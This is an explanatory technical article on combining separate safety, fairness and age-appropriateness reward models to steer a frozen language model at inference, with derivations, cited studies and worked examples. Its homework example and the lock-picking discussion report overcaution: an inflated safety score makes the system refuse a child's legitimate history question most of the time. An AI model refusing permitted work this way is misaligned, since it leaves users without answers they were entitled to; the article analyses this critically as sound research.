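# Combining separate reward models to enforce safety, fairness and age-appropriateness on one language model

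## How reward models steer a model that is not retrained

A company that offers a language model to the public wants its replies to be harmless, fair to different groups of people, and suited to the user's age. It can train the model further, or it can leave the model unchanged and add separate reward models, each of which scores replies for one of these properties. The scores then change how likely each reply is to reach the user.

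The base model writes the text, and its parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay frozen. A reward model scores a reply on a control, which is one property the operator wants enforced, such as safety.

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgments of replies, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then retrain the language model to score well on it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of that year, already describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two sometimes trade off and it is hard for a single reward model to do well on both. Steering a frozen model keeps the reward models but skips the retraining.

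### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates a reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. From the prompt x and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply or when the reply reaches a length limit.

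The probability of a complete reply y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

π_ref(y|x) = ∏ₜ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π_ref is the base model. If it gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn, the whole reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, so steering the model means changing its distribution over replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that distribution covers about 10^470 possible strings of a hundred tokens, which causes difficulty later.

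### Turning comparisons into a score

People are bad at scoring a paragraph's safety but much better at picking the safer of two paragraphs, so developers train reward models on pairs that people have compared.

The usual construction starts from a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes removing the final layer, the one that produces token probabilities, and training what remains to take in a prompt and a reply and put out a single number. Call that number r(x,y). What ties it to the human comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between two items:

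P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

For each pair in the data, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is large when the rejected reply has the higher score, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen reply's score rises further above the rejected one's. The data records only which reply people chose, with no target scores, so the model learns whatever scores best reproduce those choices.

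Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Developers can therefore set the zero point wherever they like. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that replies written by its human labellers averaged zero. A safety score of 1 means the predicted odds are about 2.7 to 1 that these labellers would judge the reply safer than one scoring 0, though it could still be unsafe.

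### What the steered model should look like

Why not just give the user whatever reply scores highest? Because the reward model learned from a limited set of texts, and somewhere among 10^470 strings there will be some with a splendid score and no merit at all. The standard objective therefore rewards a high score and charges for straying from the base model. For a steered distribution π it is:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

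The first term is the average score of replies drawn from π. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π puts probability on replies that the base model rarely writes. The number β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adds that staying close to the base model preserves its fluency.

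This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over π, so they fit inside one average:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Now define a new distribution p by multiplying each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Z(x) is there only to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(x,y) = β · log(p(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Put that into the objective, and the base model's probabilities cancel:

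J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The first term does not contain π, so no choice of π can change it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best π is therefore p.

Tilting multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(score/β). When β is small, the scores dominate, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the best-scoring reply that the base model can produce. A large β leaves the base model's probabilities almost unchanged. Tilting can't produce a reply to which the base model gives zero probability, however high its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and the tilted distribution as the updated belief.

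The formula does not require training. A system can approximate p either by retraining the base model or by guiding a frozen model as it generates. Some approximation is unavoidable because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues write that estimating it takes a lot of computation, and Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, call such sums infeasible for text of any length. Practical systems score either a few finished replies or partial replies as the model writes them. Scoring partial replies is harder because an ordinary reward model is trained only on whole ones.

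### Why separate scores combine at all

Suppose there are three reward models, r₁ for safety, r₂ for fairness and r₃ for age-appropriateness, and the operator gives each a weight w_k. The combined score is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the tilted distribution becomes:

p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w₁r₁/β) · exp(w₂r₂/β) · exp(w₃r₃/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to the rescaling by Z(x)". Each control contributes one factor, and no factor depends on any other reward model. Three teams can train the three models in different years on different data, and the operator can still multiply the results. To drop a control, delete its factor.

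*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) works this out for any number of rewards. Wang and colleagues identify the result as a logarithmic opinion pool, a statistical method for merging several experts' forecasts by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power. In *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) describe an equivalence with retraining. Suppose there is one copy of the base model per control, and each copy is trained to the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same β. Each copy's probability for a reply is then raised to the power w_k, with weights that add up to one, and the results are multiplied. The product is the same distribution that training a single model on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced. If the copies are only roughly optimal, the product can differ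 from that distribution.

This is an argument that the combination is well defined, but how good it is depends on the scores and the weights. Because the factors are multiplied, one factor close to zero can give a low combined score to a reply that does well on everything else, and one very large factor can outweigh any moderate penalty from the others.

### Why do this at inference

Retraining would let the operator avoid steering the model with reward models while it is in use. But Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, note that retraining is expensive and may need repeating for each application, user population and change in safety requirements. A homework assistant might serve a 12-year-old and that child's teacher within the same minute. The operator can't retrain the model between those requests, but can change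 the weights on the reward models. In the set-up of *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the user supplies these weights as a list of numbers, and the base model never changes.

The reason to steer a model without retraining it is flexibility rather than better replies. Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters and found that Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among several replies from the frozen model came fairly close, and did about as well as a second method that also changes the model's parameters.

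Steering a frozen model with reward models requires more computation for every reply. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating 512 tokens took 48.39 seconds with three reward models guiding the frozen model, compared with 38.96 seconds with one.

### A question about the Nazis

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. A 12-year-old asks a homework assistant why the Nazis persecuted Jewish people. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the base model can write only four replies.

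| Reply | Base probability | Safety | Fairness | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full account with graphic detail | 0.4 | −2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| B: plain account suited to the age | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C: refusal to answer | 0.1 | 4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| D: adult-level account that repeats a stereotype uncorrected | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Most parents and teachers would pick B. It answers a reasonable history question at the right level.

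The operator wants the three controls to count equally, so each gets a weight of 1/3, and β is 0.5. Each score becomes a factor of exp(score × 1/3 ÷ 0.5). For the refusal, the safety score of 4 gives exp(2.67), or about 14.4, the fairness score of −0.4 gives 0.77, and the age score of 1.0 gives 1.95. Together, these factors multiply the refusal's base probability by about 21.5.

| Reply | Safety factor | Fairness factor | Age factor | Base probability × factors | Probability after tilting |
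|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.95 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| C | 14.39 | 0.77 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.63 |
| D | 1.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The fifth column adds up to 3.41, which is Z(x), and dividing by it gives the last column.

The operator wanted some of these changes. The model now almost never gives the graphic account, and the probability of the one with the stereotype has fallen from 0.2 to 0.08. But the probability of the good answer has also fallen slightly, from 0.3 to 0.27, and the child now gets a refusal nearly two times in three.

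The tilted distribution, which has a 63 per cent chance of refusal, is the best possible under the operator's objective J. It scores 0.61, compared with −0.01 for the unchanged base model and 0.38 for refusing every time. Refusing every time has a higher average reward, but the larger penalty for departing from the base model outweighs that gain.

A larger β does not fix the result either. At β = 2 the plain account comes first, with 0.37, but the graphic account is back at 0.24, and the stereotype and the refusal have about 0.20 each. The larger β weakens the filter, so more of everything the controls were meant to catch gets through.

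Without the safety factor, however, and with the other two unchanged and β still at 0.5, the plain account leads with 0.47 and the refusal falls to 0.15. The safety reward model therefore determined which response led. The operator gave all three reward models the same weight, but they did not have the same influence on the result.

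## What reward models for safety, fairness and age-appropriateness measure

The safety score of 4 that put the refusal first in the homework example was invented. The meaning of a real score depends on what the training data's labellers had to decide and how training turned their decisions into a number.

### Safety

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails*, a public dataset for training safety scores. They used a small open model, Alpaca-7B, to produce several answers to each of a set of questions that earlier researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. More than 70 crowdworkers checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, drug abuse and privacy violation. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They also ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.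 A detailed recipe for methamphetamine ranks high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. The larger release holds about 334,000 safety labels and about 362,000 comparisons for each ranking.

Ranking answers separately for helpfulness and harm seems to help. Ji and colleagues retrained Alpaca with separate scores for the two qualities, and GPT-4 rated the result more helpful than the original in 86 per cent of comparisons. When annotators ranked answers by a mixture of the two, the figure was 65 per cent. The two runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the gap.

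The harm labels train what Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, call a cost model. It is a reward model with the sign reversed, so a high score means a harmful reply. For a pair in which annotators found y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss is:

L = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂))

C is the cost, and s is +1 for a reply that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues justify these two terms by treating each label as an extra comparison between the labelled reply and an imagined borderline reply with a cost of exactly zero.

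A cost model's zero marks the annotators' line between safe and harmful, whereas an ordinary reward model's zero is arbitrary. A cost of 2 means that an annotator would call the reply harmful with probability σ(2), or 0.88, and a cost of −2 means a probability of 0.12. To use the cost model as a safety control, the operator negates the cost C to get the reward r = −C.

The sign of the score is more reliable than its size. The cost model that Ji and colleagues trained gave 95.6 per cent of test replies a score with the correct sign, but it correctly identified the more harmful of two replies only 74.4 per cent of the time. People also find comparisons harder. Crowdworkers agreed on 82 per cent of safety labels but only 61 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree about 50 per cent of the time.

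If zero also separates safe from unsafe responses in the homework example, then the plain account (safety score 1) and the refusal (safety score 4) are both safe. The refusal's three-point lead depends on the kind of judgment that people agree about least, and tilting turned that lead into a factor of 7.4.

A reply can have a high cost without being harmful in many ways. Ji and colleagues tried replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per category of harm, and used either the average or the highest of their probabilities as the cost. Models trained in these ways beat Alpaca on harmlessness in 59 and 65 per cent of comparisons respectively, against 83 per cent with the cost model. They say this is because a reply that falls into several categories can be less dangerous than one that falls into only one.

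Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply says that this takes a lockpick and suggests a locksmith, but gives no method. The cost model still gave it 0.80, on the harmful side. A reply that refuses to help with stealing government data, and calls social engineering dangerous and unethical, got 0.70. A reply that warns a child about a danger by name could therefore be scored as more harmful than one that doesn't mention it. Pandit and colleagues add that the model can miss harmful replies that avoid the trigger words.

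They also object to the ranking term. Five replies to one question give ten pairs to rank but only five labels, so the rankings may outweigh the labels and push the cost of the riskiest safe reply above zero. They construct a case where this happens. The rankings and labels need not conflict, since costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 would satisfy all ten rankings and all five labels. The error can arise when the model fails to fit all its training data, and the 95.6 per cent accuracy suggests that it is uncommon on similar text. The lock-picking example is better evidence, although there are few such examples and they come from researchers with a rival method. Their own cost model learns only from labels, which count any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so it would serve a chemistry teacher poorly.

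The 14 categories also include stereotypes and sexually explicit content, so a safety score built on them already measures part of fairness and age-appropriateness. An operator who adds separate reward models for those will count some faults twice.

### Age

BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs without recording the age of the person asking, but a score for age-appropriateness depends on that age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of a child who asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer with adult detail may suit a 16-year-old but be wrong for a 7-year-old. The score is therefore a function r(x, y, a) of the prompt x, the answer y and the user's age a. Without a, the reward model has to infer the age from the prompt.

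Arif and colleagues built KIDBench, a set of 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, in ten categories including bullying, online privacy and ordinary curiosity. A language model acting as judge marks each reply from 1 to 5 on each of content safety, fit to the child's development, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. It adds a sixth mark for cultural fit when the test names a country. A bare refusal does not count as a good answer. When the questions gave no hint of the user's age, a quarter of the replies refused without offering guidance, and 88 per cent were at the wrong developmental level.

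The judge is a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Arif and colleagues trained a smaller, cheaper model, KIDGuardLlama, to imitate the judge's marks. The two models' marks have a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they ranked the replies in the same order. KIDGuardLlama gives the same mark as the judge 80 per cent of the time and is within one mark 96 per cent of the time.

Those figures measure agreement with DeepSeek, not with people. DeepSeek scored more strictly on average than the six other models considered as judges, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated its scores directly against experts' scores. If DeepSeek is too strict, a model that imitates it well will be too. Some indirect evidence supports KIDGuardLlama's scores. When they were used as the reward in training a child-friendly model, each of three human annotators preferred that model's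 replies to those of a strong competitor in 53 to 56 of 90 cases. But the model had already been trained on a large set of selected good answers, so KIDGuardLlama's scores explain only part of this result.

*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) grades replies on a different scale. Its test set has 100 prompts for ages 7–12 and 100 for ages 13–17. Human annotators labelled each reply from 0, a firm refusal with an explanation, to 5, a reply that encourages the harm. A developer could train a reward model on such labels, but it would reward something quite different from KIDGuardLlama, because the best grade on the scale is a refusal. That makes sense for prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, but on the question about the Nazis such a reward model would favour the refusal over the plain account.

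The labels can be puzzling. In the published example of grade 3, partial compliance, a child asks about vomiting to lose weight. The reply warns that this is harmful and recommends a health professional, which is hard to describe as compliance. The two age bands also contain different kinds of prompt. Of the younger group's 100 prompts, 38 concern illegal activities and none concern self-harm. The largest category for teenagers is mental health and over-reliance on the chatbot. So readers can't tell from the set whether the same reply to the same question should get different grades for an 8-year-old and a 16-year-old.

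Arif and colleagues put their questions to 13 models in three ways and found that indicating the user's age raised the marks considerably. With no hint that the user was a child, the models' average marks ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5. Wording that suggested a child, such as a mention of a school friend, raised the marks by 0.89 on average. Telling the models that they were "responding to a child aged 7–11" raised them by 1.67 compared with no hint, and the best model reached 4.98.

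That improvement came without a reward model. An operator who knows the user's age can get much of the benefit from one sentence of instruction, at least in the first reply. Quality tended to fall over five-turn conversations, and stating the age did not significantly slow the fall, so scoring every reply with a reward model would help more there. A better reward model can't solve the problem of not knowing the user's age, because a question like "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" could come from an 8-year-old or from an adult planning a retirement party.

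### Rules that change at run time

A company with users of many ages could train a separate reward model for each age band, or a single model that reads the rules along with the reply. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the second kind for safety. It takes a conversation, a reply and a written set of rules, and returns a verdict and a score between 0 and 1. The score uses the probabilities the model gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next token.

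It is difficult to train the model to apply the rules instead of a general notion of harm. Jiang and colleagues used another language model to write rules that would reverse the verdict on an existing conversation. They also wrote stricter and looser versions of the same rule, and trained the reward model to give a reply a lower score under the stricter one. They kept a pair only if a classifier applying the stricter rule flagged nearly everything it flagged under the looser one.

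The model scored 0.946 on CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar rules, and the best of the other models scored 0.869. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed violations and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. On a second test, DynaBench, its lead was much smaller, 0.758 against 0.734.

In one experiment, the model called 84.3 per cent of the offending replies unsafe when a rule prohibited their content. Deleting the rule lowered the share only to 71.8 per cent, but replacing it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content lowered it to 13.5 per cent. An operator who wants frank answers about drugs for adult users should therefore write a permission into the rules rather than just delete the prohibition.

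Jiang and colleagues tested their scores as a reward for training other models, in settings such as film production and language learning. They did not test an age band or use the scores to steer a frozen model. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, had earlier adapted the generating model itself to changeable safety rules. An advantage of putting the rules in the reward model is that the base model doesn't need to be able to follow them.

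OpenAI has described a combined score of its own. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a weighted sum of rule scores to the score of a helpfulness reward model:

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

Most of the φᵢ are a grading model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the reply is true, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. Specific statements avoid some of the unintended preferences that human labelling introduces. In one of the company's experiments, annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. However, the grading model has to be large. The largest one judged 94 per cent of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44 per cent, so a system that scores replies while users wait would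 have to run a model that large for every reply.

The sum has the same form as the combined score for a frozen model, but OpenAI used it only in training. OpenAI's rules cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but include no age setting. Neither OpenAI's paper nor Meta's Llama 2 report describes a deployed assistant that applies an age setting through combined reward models.

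### Fairness within one reply

A reward model can score a reply for unfair content, such as a stereotype or a conclusion drawn from someone's race. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained one to score the written reasoning a language model produces before a decision.

The training questions for the Fairness Reward Model came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions often give too little information for an answer, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. Llama models produced about 255,000 reasoning steps on these questions, and GPT-4o-mini marked each step as biased or unbiased. On a sample that three of the researchers labelled themselves, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75 per cent of the time, while they agreed with one another 88 per cent of the time. The trained reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1,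 and a chain of reasoning gets the average of its steps' scores.

The system makes a decision by sampling 32 chains and taking a weighted vote, with each chain's weight proportional to exp(score/τ). This is tilting applied to a sample, with τ in place of β. In one case about whether a defendant would reoffend, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.931 and a chain that used race as evidence scored 0.699. With τ at 0.2, the first chain gets 3.2 times the weight of the second.

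Hall and colleagues tested the model on records of American defendants. The gap between African American and white defendants in false positives, meaning people wrongly predicted to reoffend, shrank by 25 to 75 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Gaps also narrowed in comment moderation and in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The benefit was less consistent when a Mistral model did the reasoning, and for the defendant records one of the two fairness measures was then worse than under a simple majority vote.

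GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a step as biased merely because it named a group, and the reward model seems to have learned the same error. A reasoning chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its decision on other grounds scored 0.744, while one that based its decision partly on race scored 0.745. An honest answer to the homework question has to name Jewish people and describe what the Nazis believed about them, so steering with a fairness score that has this fault could penalize the reply the operator wants.

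### Fairness across many replies

Suppose 200 teenagers with the same grades and interests ask an assistant what to study. Half mention that they are boys and half that they are girls. The assistant recommends either engineering or nursing to each of them, always politely and with accurate reasons.

| Users | Told to consider engineering | Told to consider nursing | Fairness score of every reply |
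|---|---|---|---|
| 100 boys | 70 | 30 | 0.9 |
| 100 girls | 30 | 70 | 0.9 |

Every reply passes. Nursing is a perfectly good suggestion for a girl, and so is engineering. But the two groups are getting different advice, and the fairness score does nothing about it. For a girl, the tilted probability of hearing about engineering is:

0.3 · exp(0.9/β) / (0.3 · exp(0.9/β) + 0.7 · exp(0.9/β)) = 0.3

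The exponentials cancel for any value of β. Raising the weight on fairness also has no effect, because the two possible replies have the same score.

The Fairness Reward Model narrowed gaps between groups, but it scored written reasoning, where some of the bias was expressed in words. Hall and colleagues note that it is less likely to detect bias that appears only in statistical patterns. The advice in the table is an extreme case of such bias.

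Research on image generation deals with the problem by scoring sets of outputs. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, generate a batch of images from one prompt, use classifiers to sort the people shown by gender, age and race, and reward each image according to the counts. For gender, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is:

r = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

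N is the number of images in the batch, and N_k is the number in the same category as the image being scored. If eight images out of ten show women, each of the eight gets a reward of log(2/8), or −1.39, and each of the two that show men gets +1.39. Because the reward depends on the other images in the batch, the same image of a woman would get +1.39 in a batch of ten with only two women.

Chen and colleagues use these rewards to retrain an image model, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a frozen one. They also test prompts such as "a professional person", because a model whose pictures of "a person" look balanced can still produce skewed ones when the prompt has a social meaning. Their target is equal numbers in each category. That would be the wrong target for study advice, which doesn't need to steer equal numbers of teenagers into each career. The aim there is for boys and girls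 with the same grades and interests to hear each suggestion equally often.

A correction to a text reward model could achieve this. To raise the girls' chance of hearing about engineering to one half, it would add a bonus b to those replies such that 0.3 · exp(b/β) = 0.7. With β at 0.5 and a weight of 1 on the fairness score, b is 0.42. The boys would need the same bonus on nursing. But 0.42 is calculated from the 30 and the 70 in the table, and no single conversation contains those numbers. The operator has to collect the model's replies to many real or simulated users who ask the same question, and know which group each user belongs to. Because the base model is frozen, the counts for this question stay valid, but a question about apprenticeships would need its own counts.

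## Applying the scores during generation

A system can apply its reward models to complete replies, to blocks of a few tokens, or to each token as the base model writes it. Scoring early lets the system drop a bad reply before finishing it, and the user can start reading sooner. But the reward models must then score unfinished replies, and ordinary reward models learn only from finished ones.

In the procedures below, N is the number of candidates the system compares, K is the number of controls and L is the length of the reply in tokens.

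### Complete replies

The simplest procedure is best-of-N. The base model independently writes N replies to the same prompt, and each of the K reward models scores every reply. The software combines each reply's K scores into one number, such as a weighted sum, and sends the user the reply with the highest combined score.

In best-of-N, the number of candidates, N, sets how much the scores count, instead of β. In the homework example with equal weights, the combined scores are 1.53 for the refusal, 0.57 for the plain account, 0.13 for the reply with the stereotype and −0.90 for the graphic account. Best-of-N therefore selects the refusal whenever the base model writes one among the N candidates, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^N.

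| Procedure | Graphic account | Plain account | Refusal | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Best of 10 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Best of 20 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Tilting with β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The child usually gets the plain account when there are four candidates, but nearly always gets a refusal when there are 20, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the reply with the inflated safety score.

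Best-of-N stays fairly close to the base model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a known upper limit on the KL divergence from the base model, log N − (N−1)/N, which is 2.05 for 20 candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand. The paper also cites a proof that best-of-N comes close to sampling from the tilted distribution.

Any reward model from the previous section works here unchanged, because it scores the kind of text it was trained on. But the base model has to write N × L tokens, and the user sees nothing until the last candidate is complete. Mudgal and colleagues consider that wait intolerable for something like an essay.

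### Blocks of tokens

Mudgal and colleagues also describe a procedure that chooses between candidates every M tokens:

1. The base model writes N different continuations of the text so far, each M tokens long.
2. A value function for each control scores each continuation. A value function is a model that predicts, from an unfinished reply, the score the finished reply will get.
3. The software appends the continuation with the highest combined value to the reply and discards the others.
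4. The process repeats from the longer text until the chosen continuation contains the end-of-reply token.

The base model still writes about N × L tokens in total, but the user can read the first block as soon as the system has chosen it. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. This makes sense because each new set of candidates continues the best text found so far, whereas best-of-N discards a reply with an excellent first half and a poor second half.

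Choosing a candidate for every block also takes the text further from the base model. The upper limit on the KL divergence rises by log N − (N−1)/N with each block, so longer replies have a higher limit. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) used 16 candidates per 16-token block for replies of up to 256 tokens, which gives a limit of about 28, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Mudgal and colleagues had confined their measurements to values below 10, because beyond that the output shows clear signs of overfitting to the reward. The true divergence may be well under the limit, but an operator who moves from best-of-N to blocks should probably use fewer candidates.

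Son and colleagues also varied the block size. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, blocks of 16 tokens worked better than blocks of 64 or 256. On a second dataset, they tried blocks as short as four tokens, and blocks of 16 and 32 worked best. They suggest that a value function has trouble telling very short blocks apart.

If the system shows each block immediately and every candidate for the tenth block is unsafe, the user has already read the first nine. Best-of-N can reject the whole reply before the user sees any of it.

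### Single tokens

At each step, the base model computes its usual probabilities for the next token. The software takes the N likeliest tokens and adds each in turn to the text so far. Every control then scores each of these N slightly longer texts, and the software draws the next token from the tilted probabilities:

π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · exp((w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K)/β)

Here s_k is the score from control k for the text that ends in yₜ. The rescaling is easy because the sum runs over only the candidate tokens, not every possible reply. The base model writes only one reply, but the controls produce N × K scores for each of its tokens.

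The table compares the work for a 256-token reply with 16 candidates and three controls. The second row uses blocks of 16 tokens.

| Procedure | Tokens the base model writes | Scores | Rounds of scoring | Text the user waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 4,096 | 48 | 1 | the whole reply |
| Blocks | 4,096 | 768 | 16 | 16 tokens |
| Single tokens | 256 | 12,288 | 256 | 1 token |

Scores differ in how much computation they take. If the scoring models save their computations on text they have already processed, each score requires them to process 256 new tokens in best-of-N, 16 with blocks and one with single tokens. The total is then the same for all three procedures, N × K × L or 12,288 tokens, but they differ in how much of the work can happen at once. Best-of-N can score everything in one batch, while the token-level procedure has to stop generating 256 times to score candidates.

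### Why half a sentence is hard to score

Suppose the homework assistant has written "The Nazis said that Jewish people were to blame for". The reply may go on to explain that the claim was false, or it may leave it uncorrected. A fairness model trained on finished replies scores the fragment as if it were the whole answer, which would be a bad one. The system may then steer away from this opening, even though it could lead to the reply the operator wants.

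ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores unfinished replies with ordinary reward models in this way. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that such a model may give an unfinished reply any score, because its training loss depends only on the scores of complete replies.

They give the example of a reward model that scores every unfinished text as zero and gives the correct score only at the last token. This model fits the training data perfectly, but steering with it would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged until the final token, which is too late to matter.

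Real reward models are probably less extreme, since a network that scores whole replies sensibly should also score nearly complete ones somewhat sensibly. The theorem shows only that training doesn't guarantee this.

One way around the problem is to complete the reply from each candidate token and score the result. Lin and colleagues note that some methods do this, but they require much more computation. For a 200-token reply with 50 candidates at each step, even one completion per candidate would require the base model to generate about a million tokens.

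### Predicting the final score

A value function does the expensive work in advance. For a given control, the value of an unfinished reply is the average score of all the ways the base model might finish it:

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[r(x,y)], with the rest of y drawn from π_ref

To train it, developers have the base model write replies to a large set of prompts and score each finished reply with the ordinary reward model. The value function then learns to predict that final score from every point in the reply. Mudgal and colleagues use the squared error:

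L = ½ Σₜ (V(x, y₁ … yₜ) − r(x,y))²

The training target for each fragment is the score of one particular ending, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average score across endings. If eight out of ten replies that begin with the fragment about blame go on to correct the claim and score 0.2 for fairness, and the other two score −0.4, the best prediction is 0.08, so the fragment is no longer scored as a bad answer.

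Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-FUDGE, after an earlier method, and propose another called CD-Q. It has the same loss but a different target. For an unfinished reply, the target is the average of the value function's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

target = Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y₁ … yₜ) · V(x, y₁ … yₜ, z)

The target at the end of the reply is the actual score, so training passes information about that score backwards, one token at a time. CD-Q can learn from replies that the base model did not write, but it still needs the base model's probabilities to compute the targets.

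The operator can combine value functions for separate controls by taking their weighted sum. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ predicts the combined score w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃. The operator can therefore train one value function per control and change the weights later, as with the reward models.

A value function depends on the base model because it predicts how that model will finish the reply. Replacing the base model may not always require retraining every value function, though, since Mudgal and colleagues report that theirs also improved the output of a base model that was not used in the training.

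The value function can be small. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-layer network that takes as input the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model already computes while generating text. Son and colleagues use one model with a separate output for each control, so a single run gives all K values. But the controls are then no longer fully separate, and adding one means retraining at least part of the shared model.

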